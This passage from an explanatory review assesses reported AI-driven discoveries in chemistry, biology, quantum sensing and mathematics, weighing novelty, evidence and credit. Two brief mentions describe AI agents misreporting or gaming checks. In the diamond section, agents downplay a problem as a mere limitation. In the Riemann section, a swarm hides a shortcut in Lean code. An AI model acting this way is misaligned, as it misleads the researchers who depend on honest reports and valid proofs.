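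OpenAI edited and published the summary after the experiment had succeeded, so it may omit dead ends. But its description of TEMPO is believable because it gives the model less credit for foresight. *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* (Jastrzębski, 2026) also says that the system initially rated TEMPO unlikely to help. Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, calls the result "engineered serendipity" and thinks the model would probably have dropped TEMPO if it could have run fewer experiments. This fits the earlier argument that unlikely ideas are practical to test when each test takes few resources.

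### The plan and the experiment

The laboratory did not run GPT-5.4's final plan. The table compares that plan with the first experiment, as Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*.

| | GPT-5.4's final plan | First experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ingredients | 500 | 96 |
| Conditions for each pair | 10 | 53 |
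| Oxidants | 6 | 10 |
| Copper, relative to the sulfonamide | 1% in the main comparison | 10% in the best condition |
| Base | Caesium fluoride | Potassium carbonate in the best condition |
| Main solvent | DMSO and water | Diglyme in the best condition |

OpenAI reports that Maria turned the proposal into detailed experiments, with slight corrections by people. The largest correction was to avoid DMSO, which chemists feared would react with the stronger oxidants. The other differences between the proposal and the experiments are not slight, so Maria presumably made most of them. GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't deserve all the credit, though the rest doesn't necessarily belong to people, since Maria is also an AI system. The dose of TEMPO changed too, which is a further reason to divide the credit. An earlier version of the plan used one molecule of TEMPO for every five of sulfonamide. The first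 experiment used equal amounts, and the best condition in the second used two molecules of TEMPO for each one of sulfonamide.

### Results from 10,080 small reactions

Each reaction had a volume of 28.6 microlitres, less than a drop of water. The robots combined 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids, making 96 pairs, and tried every pair under every condition. The first experiment had 53 conditions and 5,088 reactions, and the second had 52 conditions and 4,992 reactions.

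The first experiment kept the amount of copper constant, and TEMPO raised the average yield from 12.2% to 19.6%. None of the other nine oxidants gave a clear improvement, and most lowered the yield. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the laboratory used the stronger oxidants at half the dose and dissolved some of them with added water. But several of these lowered the yield even at half the dose, so a full dose would probably not have raised it.

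GPT-5.4 analysed the results and proposed the second experiment, which varied the amounts of TEMPO and copper along with other conditions. The best condition raised the average yield from 16.6% without TEMPO to 25.2% with it. Of the 96 pairs, the number with a yield above 30% rose from 15 to 36. Choosing the best of many conditions tends to exaggerate a gain, but yields generally rose with the dose of TEMPO, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

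OpenAI also reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (7 of 8) and 83% of the sulfonamides (10 of 12). With so few compounds in each group, these percentages are less general than they sound.

The control was the same mixture without TEMPO, which is the right comparison for measuring TEMPO's effect. A chemist choosing a method would also want a comparison with the best published one. Gandhi, Brown, Doyle and colleagues (2025) had already used 3,904 small reactions to find good conditions for coupling primary sulfonamides. Rzymkowski and colleagues took their starting conditions from that work but changed the solvent, so the gain over their control could be larger than the gain over the best earlier method.

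Why TEMPO works is still uncertain. Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that it protects the boronic acid, since the phenol side reaction fell from 37.3% to 30.2% when they added it. But the side reaction would also shrink if TEMPO only sped up the useful reaction, because less boronic acid would be left to decompose. Measuring how fast the boronic acid breaks down with copper and TEMPO but no sulfonamide would help distinguish these explanations.

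PMP, a molecule with a similar bulky ring but no unpaired electron, gave much worse results than TEMPO, so the bulky ring alone can't explain the benefit. A cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well as TEMPO and is easier to wash out of the product. This is probably the most useful finding for a manufacturer, although nobody has yet shown that the method works at industrial scale.

### Repeating the reaction by hand

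Human chemists then repeated the reaction at a larger scale with 14 pairs of ingredients. TEMPO increased the amount of product for 11 pairs and more than doubled it for eight.

The first four pairs are weaker evidence because the chemists chose them from pairs that had already done well with TEMPO. Even so, one of the four had a slightly lower yield with TEMPO (42%) than without it (49%). Yields for the other three rose from 10% to 33%, from 27% to 59% and from 36% to 99%. The comparison was demanding because the reactions without TEMPO had four times as much copper, the amount that had worked best for them in the first experiment.

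The other ten pairs are a better test because nine of their ten boronic acids had not appeared in the robot's experiments, and the amount of copper was the same with and without TEMPO. Eight pairs gave more product with TEMPO, including all seven whose boronic acids had electron-poor rings but only one of the three with electron-rich rings. For one of the other two, adding TEMPO reduced the product by about three-quarters.

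Chemists can use this pattern to decide when to try TEMPO. Tim Cernak, a chemist at the University of Michigan who reviewed the work, told OpenAI that it had a "nicely general substrate scope". The pattern qualifies that praise, and Rzymkowski and colleagues themselves say the results depend strongly on the ingredients.

The people who repeated the reactions were part of the project. As of June 2026, OpenAI had reported no independent replication and described independent replication as the next test. According to *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026), the companies published their procedures but had no plan to release the raw data from the robot's reactions. Other laboratories can therefore repeat the chemistry but can't fully check how the companies calculated their averages.

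### How new the use of TEMPO was

Patrick Lam, one of the chemists Chan–Lam coupling is named after, and his colleagues had already tried TEMPO in their early work on the reaction. It worked better than oxygen only occasionally in their few examples, and chemists mostly went on using air. Rzymkowski and colleagues found two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or 4-hydroxy-TEMPO in related reactions. GPT-5.4 had also found an older example of copper and TEMPO in this kind of coupling.

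The claim of novelty is therefore narrow. Rzymkowski and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to report that TEMPO improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides and the first to test it in Chan–Lam coupling across a wide range of ingredients. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told Buntz that the company had searched CAS SciFinder, a standard database of chemical literature, and that four outside chemists considered the finding new enough to publish.

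Those chemists had worked closely on the problem and would probably have recognised an old result. Rzymkowski and colleagues thank Lam, Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński and Abigail Doyle, whose group published the earlier study of sulfonamides. But the chemists commented on a preprint at the companies' invitation, which is less demanding than anonymous review for a journal.

The finding is a modest but real addition to chemistry. It is a stronger case than the earlier ester example because chemists had barely explored the combination and the benefit was large enough to change what they would do.

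The other three proposals suggest that TEMPO was not an isolated success. OpenAI says that experiments supported two of them and disproved the third, but the analysis was still under way in June. Three successes in four would be a good rate for research, but it would reflect the chemists' judgement as well as the quality of the model's proposals, because chemists picked these four from the top of a very long list.

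### Removing a nitrogen atom to join two carbons

The second project, with Google DeepMind, aimed to find a new way to build molecules rather than improve the yield of a known reaction. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says Gemini 4 and Maria conceived and validated the process in 31 days. Fraga (2026), in *Gemini e laboratório robótico descobrem nova reação química em apenas 31 dias*, identifies the model as Gemini 4 Argon. The companies announced the result on November 30, 2026, so other laboratories have had almost no time to repeat it.

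The process starts with a primary amine, which has a nitrogen atom attached to one carbon group, and an aldehyde, which has a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen. Both are among the commonest ingredients in drug chemistry. Two known kinds of reaction then take place in the same vessel:

1. In reductive amination, the amine and the aldehyde combine and lose water. A reducing agent adds hydrogen, which leaves a nitrogen atom with a carbon group on each side.
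2. In nitrogen deletion, another reagent adds a second nitrogen atom to the first. The two leave together as nitrogen gas, and the carbon groups on either side join directly.

The nitrogen therefore serves as a temporary link. It joins the two pieces through an easy reaction and is then removed, leaving a bond between two carbon atoms that can be much harder to make directly. Doing everything in one vessel ("one-pot") saves the chemist from purifying the first step's product, but the chemicals left over from that step must not spoil the second. A reducing agent and a nitrogen-deletion reagent could easily destroy each other, so making the steps compatible may have been the hardest part.

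Neither step was new. Reductive amination is a textbook reaction, and *Structure–Reactivity Relationships of Anomeric Amide Reagents in Nitrogen Deletion* describes a class of reagents that can already delete the nitrogen from such amines in a single step. Only the combined process was new, but it could still be valuable, because much of practical chemistry consists of getting known reactions to work together.

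Chemists can check that the nitrogen has gone by measuring the product's mass. In a hypothetical example, benzylamine and 4-methoxybenzaldehyde would first form an amine with a molecular mass of 227. Deleting the nitrogen and its hydrogen would reduce the mass by 15, to 212, a difference that a mass spectrometer can easily detect.

The mass spectrum can also reveal a likely side reaction. When the nitrogen leaves, the two carbon groups briefly separate, and some may pair with a copy of themselves. In this example, the resulting molecules would have masses of 182 and 242 instead of 212. A mass of 212 doesn't prove how the atoms are connected, so chemists also use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which gives a signal for each kind of hydrogen atom. The signals from hydrogens on the carbons next to the nitrogen would shift once those carbons were bonded to each other.

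Other chemists challenged A-Lab's interpretation of X-ray data from supposedly new materials. The dispute showed that good analysis is especially important for robot-made products, because a robot can make thousands of samples and a systematic error in identifying them would affect every one.

### Products missing from two catalogues

*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most products of the DeepMind process have no exact match in Enamine REAL or Freedom Space 5.0, which is one argument that the process is novel. These are enormous catalogues of molecules that suppliers haven't necessarily made but expect to be able to make on request.

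The search is good evidence that the process could give drug researchers molecules they can't easily order, but much weaker evidence that the reaction is new. Suppliers build such catalogues by using a computer to combine the ingredients they have through reactions they trust. If nitrogen deletion isn't one of those reactions, most of its products will be missing from the catalogues, even if chemists have known about the reaction for years.

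An exact search also counts a molecule as missing when the catalogue contains one that differs by a single atom. That may matter little to someone seeking a new patent, but a lot to someone seeking a new kind of drug. To establish that the process is new, someone would have to search papers and patents for the two steps in sequence, including cases where chemists purified the amine in between.

Credit is also harder to assign for this project than for the TEMPO one, where the model's part in choosing the question is much better documented. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *A new AI-based discovery in chemistry*, reports that the AI helped to identify a promising area, planned and ran the experiments and analysed the results, but would not have succeeded without people. "Helped to identify" could mean that the AI proposed the nitrogen deletion or that it ranked a list of human suggestions.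 If the AI thought of combining the two steps, this is the more inventive of Molecule.one's two results.

### How a program chooses the next experiment

In both Molecule.one projects, a language model proposed what to try, but many self-driving laboratories use a statistical program instead. Researchers at National Taiwan University, at UCLA and in North Carolina described one such laboratory in *Nature Communications* in October 2026. It varied 12 features of a catalyst recipe and tried about 1,200 recipes. The best recipe had an overpotential of 39 millivolts. The overpotential is the extra voltage a reaction needs beyond the theoretical minimum, so a lower value wastes less electricity.

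Testing every combination of 12 variables is impractical. Even if each had only three settings, there would be 3¹², or 531,441, recipes, and 1,200 tests would cover about 0.2% of them. Bayesian optimisation, the kind of search described earlier for a reactor's yield, chooses which recipes to test based on each one's predicted result and how uncertain that prediction is.

In a small example, suppose the program initially expects every recipe to have an overpotential of 80 mV, with a standard deviation of 20 mV. The first test gives 50 mV. If another recipe's result has a correlation *ρ* with the tested one, the program now predicts

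*μ* = 80 + *ρ*(50 − 80)

with a standard deviation of

*σ* = 20√(1 − *ρ*²)

Similar recipes get a high correlation. The program then calculates the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a recipe would beat 50 mV, counting any worse result as zero. If the possible results follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is

(50 − *μ*)Φ(*z*) + *σφ*(*z*), where *z* = (50 − *μ*)/*σ*

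Here *φ* is the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of *z*. The table compares three untested recipes.

| Untested recipe | *ρ* | Predicted overpotential | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 0.99 | 50.3 mV | 2.8 mV | 1.0 mV |
| Fairly similar | 0.90 | 53.0 mV | 8.7 mV | 2.2 mV |
| Very different | 0.30 | 71.0 mV | 19.1 mV | 1.3 mV |

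The program would test the fairly similar recipe next. The almost identical one has the best predicted result, but it can't improve much on the existing result. The very different one might be excellent but will probably be poor. After each test, the program recalculates all its predictions, and as the data accumulate it concentrates its tests on the best regions.

Someone still has to set up the search by choosing the variables, their limits and the result to improve. These choices can matter more than the calculation. If the best heating temperature is 900 °C and the search stops at 800 °C, the program will never find it. La Agente Óptima is an agent system intended for this setup work. An agent could notice that the best recipes cluster at the upper limit and extend the range.

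Choosing what to optimise also takes judgement. Rzymkowski and colleagues wanted a method that works for many ingredients, so they ranked their conditions by how often the yield exceeded 30% rather than by the average yield. A program that maximised the average might have selected a condition that worked very well for a few pairs of ingredients and failed for the rest.

Agents can also bring biases to the set-up, like the preference for certain ligands in the Crucible tests. If an agent leaves a good ligand off the list, the optimiser can't correct the mistake.

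### A better recipe without an explanation

The optimiser can find good recipes without an explanation of why they work. If its best catalysts all come from a hotter furnace, the heat might have made the metal particles smaller, driven off an impurity or changed how the metal bonds to its support. The optimiser's predictions would be the same in each case.

To find the cause, a chemist has to change one of these things and keep the others fixed, for instance by making particles of two sizes at the same temperature. An optimiser is unlikely to select that experiment, because at least one of the two catalysts will probably be worse than the best so far. Shang and colleagues' comparison catalyst helped isolate a cause in this way, as did the PMP test in the TEMPO project.

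Industry uses many catalysts that nobody fully understands, so a recipe can be very valuable without an explanation. But an explanation helps chemists predict what will happen with a different metal or reaction, whereas an optimiser usually needs new data.

### The work that robots leave to people

Robots can run some reactions so quickly that this step is no longer the slowest part of a project. Molecule.one (2025) reported running 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, the whole TEMPO experiment would have taken less than six days. The project took three months, from the first prompt on March 4 to sharing the results with outside experts on June 4. Most of that time must have gone on other work, such as selecting proposals, preparing chemicals, interpreting data, repeating reactions by hand and writing the paper. Buntz reports that people wrote the paper.

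The equipment also limits which questions agents can investigate. Rzymkowski and colleagues had to dilute their reactions to a third of the concentration they used by hand, because some ingredients wouldn't dissolve well enough for the robot. Every reaction run under the best condition also contained a second solvent, DMA, because the robot dispensed the ingredients as DMA solutions. One boronic acid and two sulfonamides ran out between the two experiments, so the laboratory had to replace them. During planning, GPT-5.4 dropped some ideas because the ingredients would be awkward to measure out with this equipment or the results would be awkward to interpret.

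These limits can bias a laboratory towards reactions that work in tiny volumes with soluble ingredients and give products its instruments can identify. A reaction that needs a solid catalyst, a pressurised gas or careful control of heat may be just as promising but never be tested. Those conditions are common in chemical engineering, so a laboratory that succeeds with drug molecules may not be able to study a reactor.

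Byrski told TechCrunch, in an interview translated by Syzov, that laboratory work is designed around people, and that details nobody used to notice become obstacles when a company tries to automate it. A chemist who sees powder sticking to the side of a vial will tap the vial without thinking. A robot needs a sensor to detect the powder and a procedure for dealing with it, or it will record the reaction as failed when it never properly started.

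### Hypotheses but no community

The catalyst search is structured problem-solving, since people defined the recipe's 12 variables and the program ranked recipes by overpotential. The TEMPO project lies somewhere between optimisation and hypothesis generation. GPT-5.4 chose the sulfonamides and came up with the question of whether the oxidant was limiting the reaction, neither of which anyone had specified. But the answers it favoured were wrong, and a wide search found the right one. Human chemists often make discoveries this way too, so the result shouldn't be dismissed, but the model deserves more credit for its question than for its prediction.

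Nitrogen deletion also required a hypothesis, because someone had to think of joining the two steps before any score could improve. An optimiser adjusting the temperature of a reductive amination would not have come up with this. If a full record shows that Gemini had the idea of joining the steps, it will be good evidence that a model can propose a useful new chemical process.

None of the three projects had a community of agents that chose their own work and built on one another's findings. The TEMPO project was a pipeline in which GPT-5.4 wrote proposals, Maria ran them and GPT-5.4 examined the results, with chemists deciding what went forward. A community might have improved it by adding an agent to challenge the result. Such an agent could have asked for a direct comparison with the best conditions from Gandhi and colleagues, which would have used only 96 more wells.

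## Reported discoveries in biology, physics and mathematics

Outside chemistry, some groups of agents have had more control over what they investigate. In 2026, one group noticed an unfamiliar enzyme system in viral DNA, and another chose a question about diamond, worked out an answer and tested it. Neither result is yet a major discovery. The major discoveries have come in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI has settled famous questions that people posed decades earlier.

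### An enzyme system in viral DNA

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported the first result from a biology group the company formed in the spring. The researchers asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools. The gene for the enzyme often has a partner gene beside it, so an unusual neighbouring gene can be a clue to a new function.

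*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search of a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the human researchers.

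The best-known report came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar. The researchers named these systems array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART). Each system has the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

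The layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR also has an array of repeats, and the RNAs made from it guide a protein to its target. However, ART lacks the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that conventional searches sort genes by features specified in advance. Standard software can find repeats, but someone has to think of looking for them beside these enzymes. The agent noticed the repeats even though its instructions hadn't mentioned them. That is closer to posing a new question than improving a catalyst recipe is.

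### What the enzyme system does

Human scientists did all the biochemistry, as Torres (2026) notes in *No. 027*. They found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from the array 15 minutes after infection. The phage probably uses RNA that it makes in such large amounts, but this is not direct evidence of a function.

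When Anthropic announced the result in September, its scientists did not know what the system does. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. One test is to mix the purified enzyme with the RNAs and look for DNA copies. Another is to delete the array from a phage and see whether the phage can still infect bacteria.

The Chinese article *AI agents independently discover an unknown enzyme system* (Zhang Mengran, 2026) reports that Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology. That seems fair, because an unexplained array can lead to an important discovery, though most presumably don't. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 but didn't show until 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses.

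The finding is therefore real and probably new, but nobody can yet judge its importance. The agents noticed the array, while people chose the type of enzyme and the database and tested the RNAs.

It is also unclear how much the group contributed. The agents reviewed one another and created their own tasks, so they were more of a community than the agents in Molecule.one's chemistry projects. But one session made the key observation, and the main benefit of running 949 sessions may have been that they could read more DNA. A single agent with the same budget might have found the array eventually. How well the method works in general also depends on how many of the other 18 reports hold up.

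### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist needs a more specific starting point, because a scientist gives it a research goal. Gottweis and colleagues at Google described the system in a February 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, and *Nature* published a later paper on it in 2026. In the 2025 version, a supervisor agent shared out the work among specialised agents, which repeated four steps:

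1. A generation agent searched the literature and proposed hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
2. A reflection agent reviewed each hypothesis for correctness, novelty and whether anyone could test it.
3. A ranking agent compared hypotheses in pairs, with simulated debates for the strongest ones.
4. An evolution agent combined and rewrote the best hypotheses, which then entered the next round.

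The ranking agent used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If hypothesis A has rating *R*_A and hypothesis B has rating *R*_B, the expected chance that A wins a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of about 76%. But an LLM judge picks the winner, so the laboratory tests matter much more.

One goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose candidates from the system's suggestions, and several of these drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One was KIRA6, which had little or no earlier evidence of working against this cancer. A second goal was to find new targets for treating liver scarring. Drugs aimed at some of the proposed targets reduced scarring in small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

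In the third test, Co-Scientist had to explain how a family of genetic elements had spread to many species of bacteria. Its top hypothesis was that the elements use tails from different phages. A group at Imperial College London had already confirmed this by experiment but had not yet published the result, so this was a rediscovery, and critics dispute how much of the answer was already in earlier papers.

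These results are good evidence that agents can propose biological hypotheses worth testing. They are much weaker evidence that agents have found new treatments, because many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. People posed all three questions and decided which suggestions to test.

### How agents chose a question about diamond

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo where the agents had more freedom. The laboratory studies nitrogen-vacancy centres, places in a diamond where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. Each centre has a spin, a magnetic property that researchers can rotate with microwave pulses and read with laser light.

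The agents had separate jobs. Proposers suggested research questions, and a principal investigator (PI) accepted or rejected them and developed the theory. A computational researcher checked the mathematics on a supercomputer, an experimentalist wrote the control software and ran the instrument, and a manager passed documents between the others. People built the apparatus, described what it could do and set its safety limits. They also asked for a mathematically substantial question in machine learning or information science in which physics was essential.

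Over about 30 hours, the PI rejected 75 proposals as already known, illogical, trivial or infeasible to test. The proposers couldn't see one another's work, yet 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals belonged to a few recurring families of ideas. After the manager listed these ideas as off limits, the next nine proposals explored seven new directions. This is direct evidence for the theoretical worry that copies of a model make similar guesses, and it suggests that listing excluded ideas can help.

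The accepted question came from a proposal that the PI had rejected but thought promising. New proposers revised it in response to the PI's criticism. At this stage, the PI was instructed to choose and strengthen the best candidate unless none was novel, feasible or impactful. The accepted question may therefore have faced a less demanding test than the 75 rejections suggest.

### Ten measurements for three pulses

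A diamond sample contains a huge number of spins, which respond slightly differently to the same pulse, and the detector measures only their average response. The agents considered sequences in which the pulses differ only in phase, which sets the axis each pulse rotates the spins around. They asked how many sequences a physicist must measure to predict the signal from all the others.

The case of two pulses shows how the answer works. A complex number *a* describes how one spin responds to a pulse, and |*a*|² is the chance that a single pulse leaves the spin in its starting state. After two pulses whose phases differ by *θ*, the chance of finding the spin in its starting state is

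1 − 2|*a*|² + 2|*a*|⁴ − 2*q*[Re(*a*²) cos *θ* + Im(*a*²) sin *θ*], where *q* = 1 − |*a*|²

Here Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts. The value of *a* varies from spin to spin, but the formula contains only five separate quantities: a constant, |*a*|², |*a*|⁴, *q* Re(*a*²) and *q* Im(*a*²). The average signal from any sequence of up to two pulses is a fixed combination of the averages of these five. Five well-chosen measurements are therefore the minimum needed to predict the average signal from every such sequence.

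The PI proved that sequences of up to *L* pulses need exactly *L*² + 1 measurements. The proposal it started from had shown only that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 would be enough. For up to three pulses, the proof reduced the number of measurements from 91 to 10. For up to six pulses, 37 measurements are enough, although there are 3,907 possible sequences if the first phase is fixed and each later pulse can have any of five phases.

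The proof assumes that each spin responds the same way throughout a sequence. The computational researcher tested what would happen if the spins also rotated unexpectedly between pulses. In a six-pulse example, the prediction error stayed at the level of ordinary measurement noise for hidden rotations up to about 1.2 degrees.

### A favourable result that the agents rejected

The agents planned to test the theory by measuring some pulse sequences and using the results to predict the signals from four others. The PI rejected the first design, which measured 14 sequences, because ordinary interpolation could have predicted the same four results. The new design measured ten sequences, five with three pulses and five with fewer. The theory predicted a particular contrast between the four remaining signals, while two interpolation methods predicted a contrast of zero.

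The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria that the PI had fixed in advance, but it failed two controls. Adding the same phase to every pulse appeared to change the signal, which it shouldn't do. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning, then jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The run alternated every ten minutes between two programs with different phase shifts, so the programs sampled the drifting signal at different times.

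The PI classified the run as inconclusive. The agents had partly caused the problem, because the PI and the manager had replaced an earlier plan for randomised 66-second cycles with the slower alternation. They now put the different phase shifts in a single program and randomised the order of the measurements, but kept the acceptance criteria. The first trial of a faster schedule failed, but the second, which used the single program, passed. A new six-hour run then met every criterion and control. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, and the prediction was 39.7 ± 1.3.

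It is encouraging that the diamond agents rejected a result that agreed with their theory. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, agents often recognised a problem but wrote it up as a limitation. The diamond agents had less room to do this because their protocol already treated any run with a failed control as inconclusive. This rule may be the easiest part of the system for other laboratories to copy.

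Repeating a run until its controls pass could bias the result, but probably not much here, since the controls don't depend on whether the theory is right. The agents have not yet faced the harder case of a clean experiment that contradicts their theory.

### How much the diamond result adds

The result is small. The formula follows from the standard quantum mechanics of a two-state spin, so the experiment did not test a new law of nature. It mainly tested whether real spins behave consistently enough for the formula to be useful, and only for four sequences of three pulses. The test allowed the contrast to differ from the prediction by up to 20%.

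The interpolation methods were also easy to beat because they used only five of the ten measurements. The agents also fitted a physical model of the spins to all ten, and comparing the formula with that model's predictions would be a better test of the formula's practical value.

The result's novelty is plausible but uncertain. The PI compared it with the five closest earlier works, but counting the independent functions in a problem is a familiar mathematical technique, and a specialist might find the same count in another field. The reviewer agents that assessed the final manuscript could do little to verify the experiment because they saw neither the code nor the raw data.

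The evidence of autonomy is stronger. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026), Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues had agents run similar diamond equipment for up to a day, but people told the agents what to find and measure. *An AI scientist for autonomous quantum microscopy of magnetic minerals* (2026) describes agents that built their own control tools from the instrument's manuals, while people prepared the samples. At the Institute of Science Tokyo, agents chose the specific question, proved the theorem and designed the test. Mansouri and colleagues did not compare the group with a single agent, so some of its six roles may have been unnecessary.

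### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematical results are much larger. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis states that all of them, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

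On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, for four reasons:

- Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
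- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check guards against the kind of hidden shortcut that Gusev and Bernal Neira described in one swarm's Lean code. The fourth guards against faults in Lean. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

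Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checks also confirmed a more general theorem about related functions. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a shorter proof of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kinds of checks.

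Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but do not yet fully understand it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove. Torres reports that other mathematicians have proposed a public project to extract a readable proof. Mathematicians want to understand a proof so that they can use its ideas on other problems.

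### Matrix multiplication and the 3SUM hypothesis

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two large matrices is one of the most common tasks in computing. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by 8. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the best possible exponent is 9/4, which means that doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, in which case doubling *n* would multiply the work by 4.

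OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. For example, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. The November paper proved that no method can have a lower exponent. Torres notes that the Lean version covers only calculations without division, whereas the written theorem allows division. This gap is probably minor, because Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that, for ordinary real numbers, division can shorten such calculations by at most a constant factor.

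The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The standard method takes about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992. Claude discovered the algorithm, the two researchers simplified and strengthened it, and Claude then checked the main results in Lean.

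The new algorithm has theoretical importance but no practical use. Ignoring constant factors, it would save less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for it to halve the steps. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were also hard, by showing that a faster method for one of them would give a faster method for 3SUM. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier, which describes the hypothesis as widely believed and mentions the many failed attempts to find a faster method.

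The algorithm also shows how a discovery can build on known results. It adapts a 1982 matrix multiplication method that computes every entry of the product. The new algorithm needs only some of the entries, so it skips any operation that contributes only to the others. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed. Researchers had already proved connections between the problems, so this improvement also led to faster algorithms for 3SUM and many others.

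### Questions that people had already posed

These results show that AI can make major new discoveries. They also refute the strong form of the earlier objection about models trained on existing text, because no existing text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and many experts believed the opposite of the other two results.

These three results are much weaker evidence that AI can choose its own questions. Riemann posed his problem in 1859, and the other two had been open for decades. People also took part in at least two of the three projects. Alpöge, a number theorist, worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, according to Maier. For 3SUM, the two human authors say that Claude found the central algorithm and that they worked on it afterwards. OpenAI's matrix paper lists no human authors, but people may still have chosen the problem or directed the search.

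For a famous open problem, much of the evidence that a discovery needs also exists already. Mathematicians agree that the answer matters, and they would probably know if somebody had found it. Once a proof checker accepts the proof, the main remaining question is who deserves the credit. An agent that proposes its own question must also show that the question is new and important.

Answering questions and asking them are not completely separate in mathematics either. A long proof depends on choosing intermediate statements worth proving, which nobody has listed in advance. Alpöge and Claude's proof, for instance, depends on a new inequality about powers of prime numbers. Choosing this inequality took some of the same skill as forming a hypothesis, but its purpose was clear because it was a step towards the goal that Riemann had set.

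### Why mathematics is ahead of laboratory science

| Result | Source of the question | Main check | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, 1859 | Several proof checkers | A proof that people can follow |
| Exponent of 9/4 | Decades of earlier research | Outside proofs of the method; Lean for most of the limit | The step about division in Lean |
| 3SUM | Decades of earlier research | Lean and two specialists | How much faster an algorithm can be |
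| Diamond measurements | Agents, within a human brief | A six-hour run with controls | Novelty; longer sequences |
| ART enzyme system | People chose the enzyme type; an agent noticed the array | RNA measurements | What the system does |
| Co-Scientist's drug suggestions | People | Tests on cells | Whether the drugs help patients |

Much of the difference between fields comes from how results are checked. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that in mathematics a computer can often check a candidate as soon as a model produces it, at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only partial information.

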